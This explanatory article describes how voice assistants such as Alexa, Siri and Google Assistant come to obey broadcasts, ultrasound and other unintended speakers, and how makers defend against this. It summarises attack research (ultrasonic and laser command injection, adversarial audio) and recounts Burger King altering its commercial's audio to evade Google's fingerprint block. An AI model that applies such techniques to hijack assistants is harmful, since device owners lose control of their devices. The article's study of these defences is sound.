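# Voice assistants obeying commands from broadcasts, ultrasound and other unintended speakers

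## How a voice assistant decides to act on a sound

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, is software that carries out spoken requests. People use these assistants through phones, watches, cars and smart speakers to play music, send messages, switch lights and buy things. Amazon (2025) counts more than 600 million Alexa devices. The device's microphone picks up every sound that reaches it, so the software has to distinguish requests from other sounds, and it sometimes fails. In January 2017, Echo owners in San Diego reported that a television presenter's remark about a dollhouse had set off their speakers. Researchers have also controlled assistants with ultrasound, which lies above about 20 kHz and is too high for people to hear, and with recordings that sound like noise to people but that the software recognizes as words. All of these are *unintended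 speakers*, meaning sources of sound that a device obeys although its owner did not mean it to.

The reasons lie in the steps between microphone and action, and one request, "Alexa, turn on the lights", is enough to show them.

### From microphone to action

Sound flexes a thin membrane in the microphone, producing an electrical signal that the hardware amplifies, filters and converts to numbers. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017), a study of ultrasonic commands, describes a design meant to keep only what people can hear, roughly 20 Hz to 20 kHz. A filter removes higher frequencies, and the usual sampling rate of 44.1 kHz cannot represent anything above about 22 kHz. This stage selects only by frequency, so it lets through the owner's voice, a neighbour's voice and a television. The study's ultrasonic commands also got through, because the microphone circuits converted them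 to audible frequencies before the filter.

Amazon's Alexa-enabled Echo speakers also use beamforming, which emphasises sound from one direction and suppresses sound from others. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes it as a way to cut out interference such as conversations outside the room. This gives the later stages a cleaner signal, but the emphasised sound may come from a television rather than a person.

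The device next checks for the wake word, the phrase that makes it start listening for a request. An Echo holds a short stretch of sound in temporary memory, continuously overwrites it and checks it for the acoustic pattern of "Alexa". It sends no sound to Amazon until it finds a match or somebody presses the button on the device.

Apple published the arithmetic behind its own wake word, "Hey Siri", in 2017. A small neural network receives about 0.2 seconds of sound at a time and estimates the probability of each of about 20 sound classes: the pieces of the phrase, silence, and other speech. The detector then adds up these estimates over time, in the order in which the phrase requires them:

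F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's score for the i-th piece of the phrase at time t, s(i) is a penalty for staying on that piece, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the piece before. F(i, t) is the best running total for reaching piece i by time t. If the total for the last piece passes a threshold, a second, larger network repeats the test, and the phone wakes only if the sound passes again. After a near miss, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, so that an owner who repeats the phrase can wake the phone. The formula measures only how closely a sound resembles the phrase and takes no account of who or what produced it.

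Once an Echo detects "Alexa", it streams audio to Amazon's servers, starting about half a second before the wake word. Larger models there check for the wake word again, and Alexa stops processing if they cannot confirm it. This check is meant to catch false activations, in which a device wakes although nobody addressed it. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a guide for other companies that build Alexa into their products, lists "Alex", "election" and "Alexis" as typical causes, along with mentions of "Alexa" in media, such as an Amazon commercial. A better model of the word "Alexa" will reject "election" but still accept the commercial, because the commercial contains the word.

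The speech recogniser, the software that turns recorded sound into words, usually runs on the company's servers. It produces several candidate sentences with a confidence score for each, and the assistant acts on the highest-scoring one. A second program sorts that sentence into an intent (here, switching something on), fills in the details (which lights), and passes the request to the program that will carry it out, which Amazon calls a skill. Outside companies write many skills and receive the content of the request but not the recording, so the maker of a lighting skill cannot examine the voice. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a skill may at most get a number that distinguishes one recognised member of the household from another.

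Language models now do much of this choosing. Alexa+, which Amazon introduced in February 2025, uses them to select among tens of thousands of services and devices, and they can carry out several actions in sequence. In Amazon's example, a user asks Alexa+ to make a lunch reservation and tell a friend about it, and Alexa+ books the table and then texts the friend. A single accepted sentence can therefore trigger more actions than it could when each request led to one skill.

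Finally, the assistant carries out the command, such as turning on the lights. Zhang and colleagues describe systems whose makers had defined the acceptable commands beforehand, so a phone that recognised "call" and a number might simply start dialling. Some actions can require a further check. Amazon, for instance, lets owners require a spoken code for purchases, but they have to switch this on.

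### Open and enrolled wake words

The early Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone whose voice was clear and loud enough. Siri on the iPhone was first trained by the owner and then responded only to "Hey Siri" in the same voice. Apple had built the underlying detector to respond to anyone nearby, and added the voice training mainly to spare owners the annoyance of unwanted activations. In 2018, Apple listed three sources of these: the owner says something similar to "Hey Siri", another person says "Hey Siri", or another person says something similar. It called the third the most annoying.

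To enrol, the owner spoke five phrases, and the phone converted the "Hey Siri" in each into a list of numbers. The conversion was designed to produce similar lists for samples of one person's voice and less similar lists for different people's voices. When the phone later detected "Hey Siri", it compared the new sample with the stored ones and woke if the average similarity passed a threshold. It also added accepted samples to the profile until the profile held 40. This made the profile more robust in real rooms, but Apple acknowledged that if enough of the early additions came from other people, the profile would stop representing the owner.

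The comparison covered only the wake word. Recognisers at the next stage typically accepted any speaker, so a visitor could finish a request that the owner had begun. Light Commands, a paper on using lasers to inject commands into microphones, explained that an attacker with one "OK Google" in the owner's voice could follow it with any command. On smart speakers an attacker did not need even that, because speaker recognition was off by default at the time.

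Apple has since extended the check. In the system it described for iOS 17, the phone tests the voice on the wake word to decide quickly whether to go on listening, then tests it again on the whole utterance, which gives it more sound to judge by. Makers of shared speakers have mostly used voice recognition to keep strangers from the owner's data, while still letting them give other commands. If Google's Voice Match finds no match, the device treats the request as a guest's and withholds personal results. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* describes a similar arrangement, in which guests can play music, set timers and ask for the news, but access to calendars and messages requires a recognised voice.

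### Three questions about a sound

An assistant could run three checks on any sound that contains its wake word. Speaker verification tries to determine whether the voice belongs to an enrolled person. Liveness detection tries to tell a human speaker from a loudspeaker. The third check is whether the sound is *device-directed speech*, the engineering term for speech addressed to the device rather than merely overheard by it.

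Each question has to be answered separately. A recording of the owner has the right voice, and only a liveness check would detect it. A dinner guest who says "Alexa, turn on the lights" is a live person addressing the device, but whether it should obey depends on what the household wants. When the owner tells a friend that Alexa turned on the lights, the voice is right and the speaker is live, but the remark is not addressed to the device.

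For years the wake word served as a rough answer to the third question, but makers are now relaxing the requirement to say it. Amazon switches on Follow Up Mode for customers who join Alexa+, which lets them make further requests without repeating "Alexa". Amazon acknowledges that the device may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. Jungco (2026), in *Gemini for Home Now Lets You Talk Without Saying ‘Hey Google’*, reported that Google made a similar change in April 2026, keeping the microphone active for a few seconds after each response.

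Clues other than the wake word can help an assistant decide whether a sound is a request. In *An Audio-Based Wakeword-Independent Verification System*, Wang, Kumar and colleagues at Amazon describe a model that uses only the half-second of sound on either side of the wake word. They trained it on recordings of "Alexa" and "Echo" and tested it on two other wake words, "Amazon" and "Computer". It performed about as well as models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples of the new word. It did worse when the owner paused after the wake word, or when a television or a conversation filled the half-second. Apple's iOS 17 system uses the request itself. A genuine request tends to have a limited vocabulary and the grammar of a query, and the speech recogniser produces few competing guesses for it but many for noise and background talk.

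These checks work better against accidental commands than against attacks. Someone who plays "Alexa, turn on the lights" through a hidden loudspeaker is addressing the device, using the vocabulary and grammar the checks are designed to accept.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Each of these checks compares a score with a threshold, and every threshold produces two kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker receives 1,000 requests from its owner and 1,000 other sounds, such as visitors' voices and television audio. With a low threshold, it might reject 10 of the owner's requests and accept 150 of the other sounds. With a high threshold, it might reject 120 requests and accept only 20 other sounds. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better detector or more information about the sound reduces both.

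The two error rates are equal at a threshold between these two settings. If the speaker rejects 50 of 1,000 requests and accepts 50 of 1,000 other sounds at that threshold, its *equal error rate* is 5%. Researchers like this measure because it summarizes the whole range of possible settings in one number. In a test with 200 randomly chosen users, Apple reduced the equal error rate of its voice comparison from 8.0% to 4.3% by replacing a simpler method with a neural network. Products can use a different threshold. In a separate test of the complete "Hey Siri" feature, the best version rejected 5.2% of genuine attempts and accepted 3.2% of other people's.

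An equal error rate can be misleading in a living room. It gives both errors the same weight, although obeying a stranger who asks for a song does much less harm than obeying one who asks for the front door to be opened. It also ignores how often each kind of sound occurs. A household might make 20 requests in a day while its television plays thousands of spoken sentences, and a detector that wrongly accepted 5% of those sentences would activate repeatedly all evening. Apple therefore counts a wake-word detector's false activations per hour, tests against thousands of hours of podcasts and other recordings, and aims to measure rates as low as one a week. Apple points out that such a detector has no equal error rate, because rejections are measured as a proportion and false activations as a frequency. Apple's 4.3% figure also describes only how often ordinary users' voices resemble one another,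 so it doesn't show how the system would respond to a recording of the owner.

### Over the air and from a file

Experimenters can play a sound to an assistant *over the air*, through a loudspeaker into the device's microphone, or feed it to the software as a file. With a file, the recogniser receives exactly the audio data the experimenter prepared. Over the air, the loudspeaker changes the sound, the walls add echoes, other noises mix in, and the microphone and its filter alter the result again. These changes are large enough to cause problems even for honest users. Apple found signs that its voice comparison did worse in large, echoing rooms and in cars.

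A recording that relies on tiny alterations may fool the software when supplied as a file but fail when played aloud in a real kitchen. A file test also skips the microphone and often the wake word. Ultrasonic commands work only over the air because they depend on the microphone hardware; Zhang and colleagues played theirs to 16 models of phones, speakers, cars and other devices. File tests are realistic when users can upload recordings, as may well be the case with an audio language model, a large language model that takes in sound directly without first turning it into text.

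### Audible, inaudible and disguised

Unintended speakers can be grouped by what a person in the room would notice. Audible ones include television presenters, advertisements, visiting children and a voice through an open window, and anyone present hears the command as clearly as the device does. Inaudible commands reach the microphone as ultrasound, and anyone present may notice nothing until the device responds.

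Disguised commands are adversarial audio, which is sound altered so that a machine detects something people do not. A listener may notice only a burst of noise or a piece of music while the recogniser picks out a command. Zhang and colleagues considered earlier examples conspicuous because people could hear a sound even when they could not make out any words.

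## Advertisements, news programmes and speeches that set off devices

The best-known unintended speakers outside the laboratory are voices on television. In most of these cases, someone elsewhere said a genuine wake word, a loudspeaker played it in a room with a listening device, and the detector matched it correctly.

### The dollhouse broadcast

On 5 January 2017, the San Diego station XETV ran a story about a six-year-old girl in Texas who had reportedly bought a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Echo. The anchor, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a ..." Viewers around San Diego then complained that their own devices were ordering dollhouses, according to ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017).

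It is unclear whether any orders went through. *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) reported that "a handful" of people said their Echos had tried to buy a dollhouse, but Patton did not think any device had completed a purchase. The fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none.

Amazon's ordering procedure makes completed purchases unlikely, because a customer has to ask Alexa to order a product and then answer "yes" when Alexa asks for confirmation. Snopes tested two devices about a month after the broadcast and could not buy anything without first getting a price and a request to confirm. Those later tests don't prove how an Echo behaved that morning. To complete an order, an Echo would have had to treat a remark in the past tense as a request and then pick up a "yes" from somebody in the room or from the television.

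Amazon doubted the Texas story too. It told Adweek that the girl would have had to place two orders by accident and then accidentally confirm both. Snopes noticed that the family's Alexa log seemed to show Alexa replying that it could not find an answer.

The incident was therefore smaller than the headlines suggested. Some Echos woke, and a few may have begun a purchase. This was possible because Amazon shipped the Echo with voice purchasing on and the purchase code off.

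### Burger King and Google Home

Three months after Patton accidentally set off the Echos, Burger King deliberately triggered Google's speakers. On 12 April 2017 the company released a 15-second commercial in which an actor dressed as an employee complained that 15 seconds was too short to describe a Whopper, then asked, "OK, Google, what is the Whopper burger?" A Google Home within earshot, or an Android phone with voice search enabled, would look up the burger and read out the beginning of its Wikipedia article. Kell (2017), in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, reported that Burger King called the triggering intentional and that Google was not involved.

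Google's 2017 Super Bowl commercial included "OK, Google" and reportedly set off people's devices (Anderson, 2017, *How Burger King revealed the hackability of voice assistants*). That seems to have been a mistake, but Burger King's commercial later that year was apparently the first from a major company to set off devices deliberately.

The campaign also depended on a Wikipedia article that anybody could edit, because Google Home took its answer to the actor's question from there. Shortly before the launch, somebody had given the article a new opening line about a "flame-grilled patty made with 100% beef with no preservatives or fillers". The Verge found that the line came from an account with the same name as the Instagram account of Burger King's marketing chief. Viewers then made their own changes. One version listed cyanide among the ingredients, and Price (2017), in *Watching Burger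 King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, mentions others with rat, toenail clippings and a "medium-sized child". The Verge's reporters also briefly altered the article, and Google Home was reading out their text within minutes.

According to NDTV, Google stopped the commercial from triggering its devices less than three hours after the advertisement came out. IOL's *Burger King ad threatens to renew debate* (2017) reported that a Google Home then lit up at the actor's line but stayed silent. It still answered a person in the room who asked for the definition of a Whopper burger. This suggests that Google blocked the recording rather than the question itself, probably using an acoustic fingerprint, a short code that lets a system recognise a recording.

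Consistent with that explanation, Burger King then altered the audio and ran very similar commercials that night during the Jimmy Kimmel and Jimmy Fallon shows. Its spokeswoman told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that they "100% triggered" the speakers. That figure is the company's own, and Burger King was seeking publicity. In the same statement it boasted of a 300 percent rise in "social conversation" on Twitter compared with the day before.

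Many viewers found the advertisement a nuisance, and several experts Anderson interviewed expected such stunts to die out because brands do not want to annoy millions of people. The advertising industry received it better, and the campaign won the Grand Prix in the Direct category at the 2017 Cannes Lions festival. 9to5Google's *Burger King's Home-triggering 'Ok, Google' ad nabs award* (2017) reports that it was also called the "best abuse of technology".

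### South Park and the cat food order

The animated comedy *South Park* opened its 21st season on 13 September 2017 with "White People Renovating Houses", in which the character Cartman keeps giving commands to his Echo and Google Home. Speakers in viewers' homes responded too. Pullen (2017), in *Amazon Echo Owners Were Pranked by South Park*, describes reminders, alarms and additions to shopping lists, many of them obscene. The evidence is mostly clips that viewers posted on Twitter, which don't establish how many homes were affected. International Business Times wrote in *'South Park' Season Premiere Sets Off Amazon Echo, Google Home Speakers* that the writers had more than likely intended it.

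The commands in the episode were harmless, but they took effect more easily than Patton's remark could. Setting an alarm or adding something to a list is easy to undo, so an assistant can reasonably do it without asking for confirmation. A purchase needed a "yes", which a broadcast could not easily supply.

A British television advertisement for the Echo Dot seems to have caused a viewer's own Echo Dot to order cat food. In the advertisement, a man said "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food". The viewer complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, the UK's advertising regulator. Amazon checked its records and confirmed that the device had ordered Purina cat food on the day the viewer saw the advertisement, according to The Independent's *Amazon Echo-speaker advert cleared after it ordered cat food for viewer*. The viewer cancelled the order at once.

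This case is better documented than the dollhouse orders because the seller confirmed it, although it concerns only one household. It also casts doubt on Amazon's account of its safeguards. The company told the regulator that it marked its advertisements so that they would not trigger devices, and that it would automatically cancel any order the customer did not confirm. Either the marking failed in this home or something else in the room placed the order. Amazon might have cancelled the order automatically if the customer had not done so first.

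The regulator accepted that Amazon had taken precautions and cleared the advertisement in February 2018. The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) called the decision the regulator's first ruling on a television advertisement that had accidentally activated a voice assistant.

### The Meta Connect keynote

In September 2025, eight years after the dollhouse broadcast, a demonstration at Meta's Connect conference caused the same sort of failure in smart glasses. Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses have an assistant that wakes to "Hey Meta". Their Live AI feature keeps a conversation open, so the wearer need not repeat the wake word, and sends the assistant a continuous view of what the wearer sees. In the demonstration, the chef Jack Mancuso, in a kitchen on Meta's campus, said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" and asked for help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce.

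When the session started, the assistant complimented Mancuso's ingredients. But when he asked what to do first, it kept saying that he had already combined the base ingredients. Mancuso gave up, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, blamed the Wi-Fi.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave a different explanation on Instagram afterwards. TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* quotes him as saying that Mancuso's command, broadcast over the venue's speakers, "started every single Ray-Ban Meta's Live AI in the building". Meta had also routed Live AI traffic from the building to a development server to isolate the demonstration, but the rerouting applied to everybody on those access points, so the audience's glasses overloaded the server that the chef was using. "We DDoS'd ourselves," Bosworth said, referring to an attack that floods a server with traffic from many sources.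 The rehearsal had gone smoothly because far fewer glasses were in the building.

Bosworth's account explains the overload better than it explains the odd answers. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) suggests that the failing server may have fallen back on stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta may have partly staged the demonstration. Neither possibility affects the point about the wake word.

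The trouble came from many pairs of glasses responding to one voice at the same moment, though no single pair did anything harmful. A test of one device in a quiet room would never reveal this. UploadVR argues that voice authentication, which Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant had but Meta's lacked, would have prevented it. That seems right for glasses, which normally have one user, unlike a kitchen speaker.

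### How often devices wake by mistake

In the cases above, the loudspeaker played the actual wake word. Assistants also wake to sounds that resemble it, and ordinary people experience this far more often than broadcast pranks. Researchers measured the rate of these false activations in 2020 and 2021, on devices that are now at least five years old.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London used television as a stand-in for household conversation. They chose 12 popular shows of different genres, 134 hours in all, and played them twice near smart speakers in the United States and Britain. They studied speech that did not contain the wake word, so any activation would be false. To detect activations, they used cameras to record the lights that show a speaker has woken, and also examined the devices' network traffic and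 the recordings kept by the companies' cloud services.

The highest observed rate was 0.95 false activations per hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words spoken. At that rate, a device beside a television that is on for four hours a day could falsely activate about 27 times a week. On some devices, one in ten false activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture a couple of sentences.

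In the same year, a team at Ruhr University Bochum and its partners tested more makes of speaker and focused on which sounds set them off. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), by Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, covers 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom and three Chinese companies. The researchers played television series, news and speech datasets in English, German and Chinese. A light sensor on each device detected when its indicator came on, and the researchers then checked the recording for what had just been said.

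Researchers found hundreds of accidental triggers and published a dataset of more than 1,000 verified ones. Depending on the pronunciation, "unacceptable" could wake Alexa, "OK, cool" could wake Google's assistant, "a city" could wake Siri and "Montana" could wake Microsoft's Cortana. Most of these share a sequence of sounds with the real wake word, even when the spelling is quite different.

Testing with television programmes reveals only the false triggers that happen to be in their scripts. *FakeWake* (2021), by Chen, Bai and colleagues, describes a system that searched for them automatically and produced 965 sound-alike phrases for eight popular English and Chinese smart speakers. The researchers then fitted a simple, readable decision model to identify which sound features led the detectors to accept a phrase. They used these findings to strengthen the detectors, which then resisted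 the sound-alikes and also did better on the original data.

The Northeastern and Imperial figure is a rate, so it gives some idea of what owners would have experienced. The phrases that the Bochum and *FakeWake* researchers collected show how varied the triggers are, but they can't be converted into activations per day, because that also depends on how often each phrase is spoken.

### Lawsuits over false activations

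The large lawsuits in this area concern what devices recorded after waking by mistake, and have mostly not addressed what the devices did in response.

Siri users claimed in *Lopez v. Apple*, a lawsuit filed in 2019, that Apple had recorded their conversations through Siri when nobody had said "Hey Siri" or pressed a button, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle the case. The settlement covers people in the United States who owned a Siri device between September 2014 and the end of 2024, and whose private communications Apple obtained, or others received, because of an unintended activation, according to the amended final approval order of 22 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc*, 2025).

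Fortune (2025) reported that, according to court documents, only 3% to 5% of eligible people were likely to claim. The $95 million settlement was about 6% of the roughly $1.5 billion that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated Apple might owe if it lost at trial. Payments began to arrive in late January 2026 under the unfamiliar label "Lopez Voice Assistant", and some recipients wondered whether they were a fraud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple is distributing $95 million Siri settlement payouts under 'Lopez Voice Assistant'* (2026).

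Google's case followed a similar course, with the first plaintiffs suing in July 2019 and Google agreeing in January 2026 to pay $68 million. Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave final approval on 13 October 2026. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reported users' complaints that Google Assistant had mistaken their words for the wake phrase, recorded them and disclosed private conversations so that Google could target them with advertising. The plaintiffs also alleged that the devices could activate at "alarm events" such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm, and that recordings went to outside contractors without consent. Google denied wrongdoing.

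About 1.49 million people claimed a share of the settlement. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that people who bought Google's devices should receive roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations were recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs. The gap between the two groups reflects a 2022 ruling in which the judge allowed the buyers to sue as a class, for breach of contract and under California's unfair competition law, but refused to certify a class of users with false-activation recordings. Those users got a class only through the settlement.

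The settlement defines false activations narrowly. Under the court-authorised *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026), a "False Accept" occurs when a device sends audio to Google because it detected the wake phrase "although a Hot Word was not spoken". Read literally, this covers somebody whose Google Home woke to "OK, cool" but not somebody whose device woke to Burger King's commercial, since the actor did say "OK, Google". According to the notice, the court had not decided who was right. Neither settlement, then, established that recording people after a false activation is illegal.

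Amazon fought its case instead of settling, and Judge Robert S. Lasnik, in Washington State, ruled on 31 March 2026. According to *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that Amazon had failed to disclose that Alexa devices are prone to "false wakes", and that it kept and used the resulting recordings even after confirming the mistake. Lasnik dismissed the class claims under the state's consumer protection law. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that he found Amazon had disclosed the possibility of accidental activations.

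Wiretap claims by people who lived with an Alexa device that somebody else had registered fared better. According to MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026), the judge ruled that Amazon is a party to the conversation when a member of the household deliberately talks to Alexa, so recording it does not violate the federal wiretap law. A false activation is different, because nobody was talking to Amazon. The judge would not rule for Amazon on those recordings, partly because it was still disputed whether the interception was intentional. It is unclear how intent applies to a machine's mistake, since one could say that Amazon never intended to record that particular conversation, or that it knowingly sold a device that was bound to record some.

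### Was the Burger King advertisement legal?

Price, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, had no doubt that Burger King "hacked Google Home". Price argued that owners use the wake phrase to control when the device records, and that the commercial took that control away, made devices send audio from private rooms to Google, and then got around Google's fix. The police might be able to get such recordings without a warrant, because American law weakly protected information that people share with a company. The blog post *Prosecute Burger King for Their Illegal Google Home Attacks in Their Ads* (2017) called for arrests under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers.

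Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, concluded the opposite, that the stunt was outrageous but apparently nothing in the law would stop another company from copying it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive marketing, declined to comment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had earlier asked the commission to investigate always-on devices, and the commission had declined.

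The computer fraud law punishes access without "authorization", which would have been difficult to apply because Google Home had no way of granting or refusing it. Any voice that said "OK, Google" could put a question to the speaker. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, blamed this design and said that Google had "opened the door" by putting such devices in people's homes. Price would reply that a device's lack of protection does not give others permission to use it. No prosecution or court ruling over the commercial has come to light, so the claim that it was lawful rests on commentators' opinions and the regulators' inaction.

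## How devices learn to ignore a broadcast

Google apparently stopped the Whopper commercial from triggering its devices by blocking one recording, and Burger King evaded the block that evening by altering the audio. Amazon had started on the same problem before it launched the Echo. Its patent *Audible command filtering* uses the term "inadvertent wake word" for a wake word that a device detects but should not obey, such as one in a television or radio advertisement. Stone (2018), in *Why Your Echo Won't Perk Up During Amazon's Super Bowl Ad*, dates the patent to September 2014 and describes two of its techniques. Amazon could send Echos a fingerprint of a commercial before it aired, or the commercial could carry an inaudible signal that made devices ignore the wake word. Amazon wanted to protect its servers as well as its customers, because a wake word in a major sports broadcast could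 set off millions of requests at once, causing a far larger overload than the one at Meta's 2025 demonstration.

### Turning a sound into a fingerprint

Amazon based its acoustic fingerprints on a 2002 design by two Philips researchers, Haitsma and Kalker, described in *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System*. They wanted a mobile phone to be able to name a song on the car radio. Comparing the audio data directly would not work, because a compressed copy of a song can sound the same as the original but contain very different data.

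Their method cuts the sound into overlapping slices, with a new slice every 11.6 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 33 frequency bands between 300 and 2,000 Hz. This produces a grid, with frequency along one side and time along the other. The computer then looks at blocks of four neighbouring cells, which cover two adjacent bands in two successive slices, and reduces each block to a single bit. If E(n, m) is the energy of slice n in band m, the bit is

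F(n, m) = 1 if [E(n, m) − E(n, m+1)] − [E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1)] > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The bit records whether one band's lead in energy over its neighbour has grown since the previous slice. If the two bands had energies of 5 and 3 and now have 9 and 4, the lead has grown from 2 to 5, so the bit is 1. If turning up the television doubles all four energies, the lead grows from 4 to 10 and the bit is still 1.

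Amazon's version follows the same outline. According to Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, published before the 2019 Super Bowl, the method steps through a grid of energies in two-by-two blocks, subtracts within each block, and keeps only the sign of the result. Amazon uses the logarithms of the energies, which should help with cheap television speakers. If a speaker weakens one band by a constant proportion, the logarithm falls by the same amount in both time slices, and the subtraction removes the change.

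To compare two recordings, the computer counts the bits that differ. In Haitsma and Kalker's scheme, 33 bands give 32 bits per slice, and 256 slices, or about three seconds of sound, give 8,192 bits. Two unrelated recordings agree only by chance, so about half of their bits differ. The researchers declared a match if fewer than 35% differed, which means fewer than 2,867 bits. They tested this rule on damaged copies of four songs, with the following results for one by AC/DC:

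| Change to the recording | Share of bits that differ | Bits out of 8,192 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression at 128 kbit/s | 8.4% | about 690 | Yes |
| Mobile phone call | 18.1% | about 1,480 | Yes |
| Mobile phone call with poor reception | 32.4% | about 2,650 | Yes, narrowly |
| Playback 4% too fast | 47.2% | about 3,870 | No |
| An unrelated recording | about 50% | about 4,100 | No |

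They also compared 100,000 random pairs of clips from a library of 10,000 songs. On average, about half the bits differed, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. From this spread they estimated that the chance of two unrelated clips matching is a few in 10²⁰. A test of 100,000 pairs is too small to confirm such a low rate, and the estimate assumes that the differences follow a bell curve far beyond the range they observed. But the true rate would still be negligible if it were billions of times higher.

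Shorter recordings provide much weaker evidence. Half a second, roughly the length of a spoken "Alexa", yields about 1,400 bits in this scheme, and by the researchers' formula about one comparison in 10,000 would be a false match. That would be too many for a server that compares each request with thousands of stored fingerprints. Amazon's servers therefore extend a fingerprint as the audio arrives and compare it repeatedly, and they need more audio when the room is noisy.

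Amazon Science reports that the fingerprints of two separate utterances of "Alexa" differ in about 50% of their bits, as those of unrelated songs do, and that only a much lower share indicates the same utterance. In 2019 VentureBeat reversed this rule, writing that fingerprints match when enough of their bits differ, which would make an Echo respond to the commercial and ignore its owner.

A fingerprint thus identifies one particular utterance, whereas a wake-word detector identifies a word and speaker verification identifies a voice. Everyone in the world shouting Alexa's name at once would not trick it into ignoring them, as Quartz joked in 2018 that it might, because each person's shout would have its own fingerprint.

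### Advertisements submitted in advance

When Amazon has a recording in advance, it fingerprints the whole recording. A speaker's processor cannot check many fingerprints, so most Echos keep a small set, generally for commercials Amazon expects to be on television at the time. The Echo compares every "Alexa" it detects with this set and does not wake if it finds a match. Amazon's servers hold a much larger set and can also use the sound that follows the wake word. If only the servers find a match, the Echo wakes briefly and then turns off again.

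Amazon used fingerprints to stop Echos from responding to its 2018 Super Bowl commercial, in which people say "Alexa" ten times in 90 seconds. Voicebot's *Alexa Super Bowl Ad Didn't Wake Up Your Echo* reported the next day that no Echo had woken, but the only source it gave was Amazon's description of the technology. Amazon's precautions for its own advertisements have failed at least once, in the case of the British viewer's unwanted cat food.

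In its current guide, *Audio Fingerprinting*, Amazon asks outside companies that say "Alexa" in their advertisements to send it the final file before release. The deadline is at least 12 business days before a television commercial first airs and at least four business days before other media appear. Advertisers must also supply the schedule and expected audience size, which presumably helps Amazon decide which fingerprints to store on the devices.

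The guide also calls for three seconds of distinguishable sound both before and after "Alexa", at about the volume of the wake word, so an advertisement cannot open with the word. This fits the arithmetic above, since the wake word alone is too short to identify a recording reliably.

Amazon says there is "not a reliable way to prevent the device from waking itself up" when an advertisement plays on the Echo itself, such as an audio commercial between songs. It recommends phrases like "just ask" instead of the wake word. Televisions with built-in assistants have a similar problem. Sony explains in *The Google Assistant comes up even when I don't say "Ok Google"* that a set's microphone may react to a commercial the set is playing, and tells owners to press the BACK button on the remote control.

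### Broadcasts that nobody announced

Fingerprints made in advance don't work for a live remark or a comedian's prank. To catch these, Amazon's servers compare each request with a fraction of the others arriving at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the servers treat it as a broadcast and ignore it. They also average the matching fingerprints and keep the result for a while, so that they can recognise a repeat even if only one home picks it up.

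Popular Science's *An 'acoustic fingerprint' should keep Alexa from waking* describes a test of this in 2019. In late January, the television host Stephen Colbert said, "Alexa, buy 20 bundles of Bounty paper towels, overnight shipping!" When a reporter later played the clip near an Echo Dot, the device woke for a moment and then turned off, as it should if the servers had stored Colbert's remark. The test used only one device and one clip, so it cannot show how often this works.

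On 2 February 2018, Amazon estimated that fingerprints made during a broadcast, though not perfect, would stop "as many as 80 to 90 percent" of devices from responding. Amazon applied this figure only to broadcasts it had not expected, but a year later VentureBeat credited it to all the fingerprinting methods together. Amazon did not explain how it arrived at the number, and "as many as" makes it a best case.

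If the figure is accurate, a talk-show host who says "Alexa" within earshot of a million Echos will still trigger 100,000 to 200,000 of them. The method probably causes some of these failures. The servers cannot recognise a broadcast until similar audio has reached them from three homes, so the earliest devices may already have responded. A noisy room also delays the match, and because the servers check only a fraction of simultaneous requests, they can miss a match.

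The method also depends on several devices picking up the same audio at about the same time. An online video with a few viewers an hour may never reach three Echos together, so the servers would have nothing to match. The servers also can't distinguish a live speaker from a broadcast when several devices pick up both. If Meta had used such a check in 2025, the chef's glasses would have sent the same words as the audience's, and the servers might have ignored the chef, the only person who meant to start the assistant.

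### Audio watermarks

An audio watermark is an inaudible mark added to a recording before it is played. A device that detects the mark doesn't need a library of fingerprints. According to Amazon Science's *Audio watermarking algorithm is first to solve "second-screen problem" in real time*, checking fingerprints takes more work as more are stored, while checking for a watermark always takes the same amount. This would suit small devices such as Bluetooth headsets.

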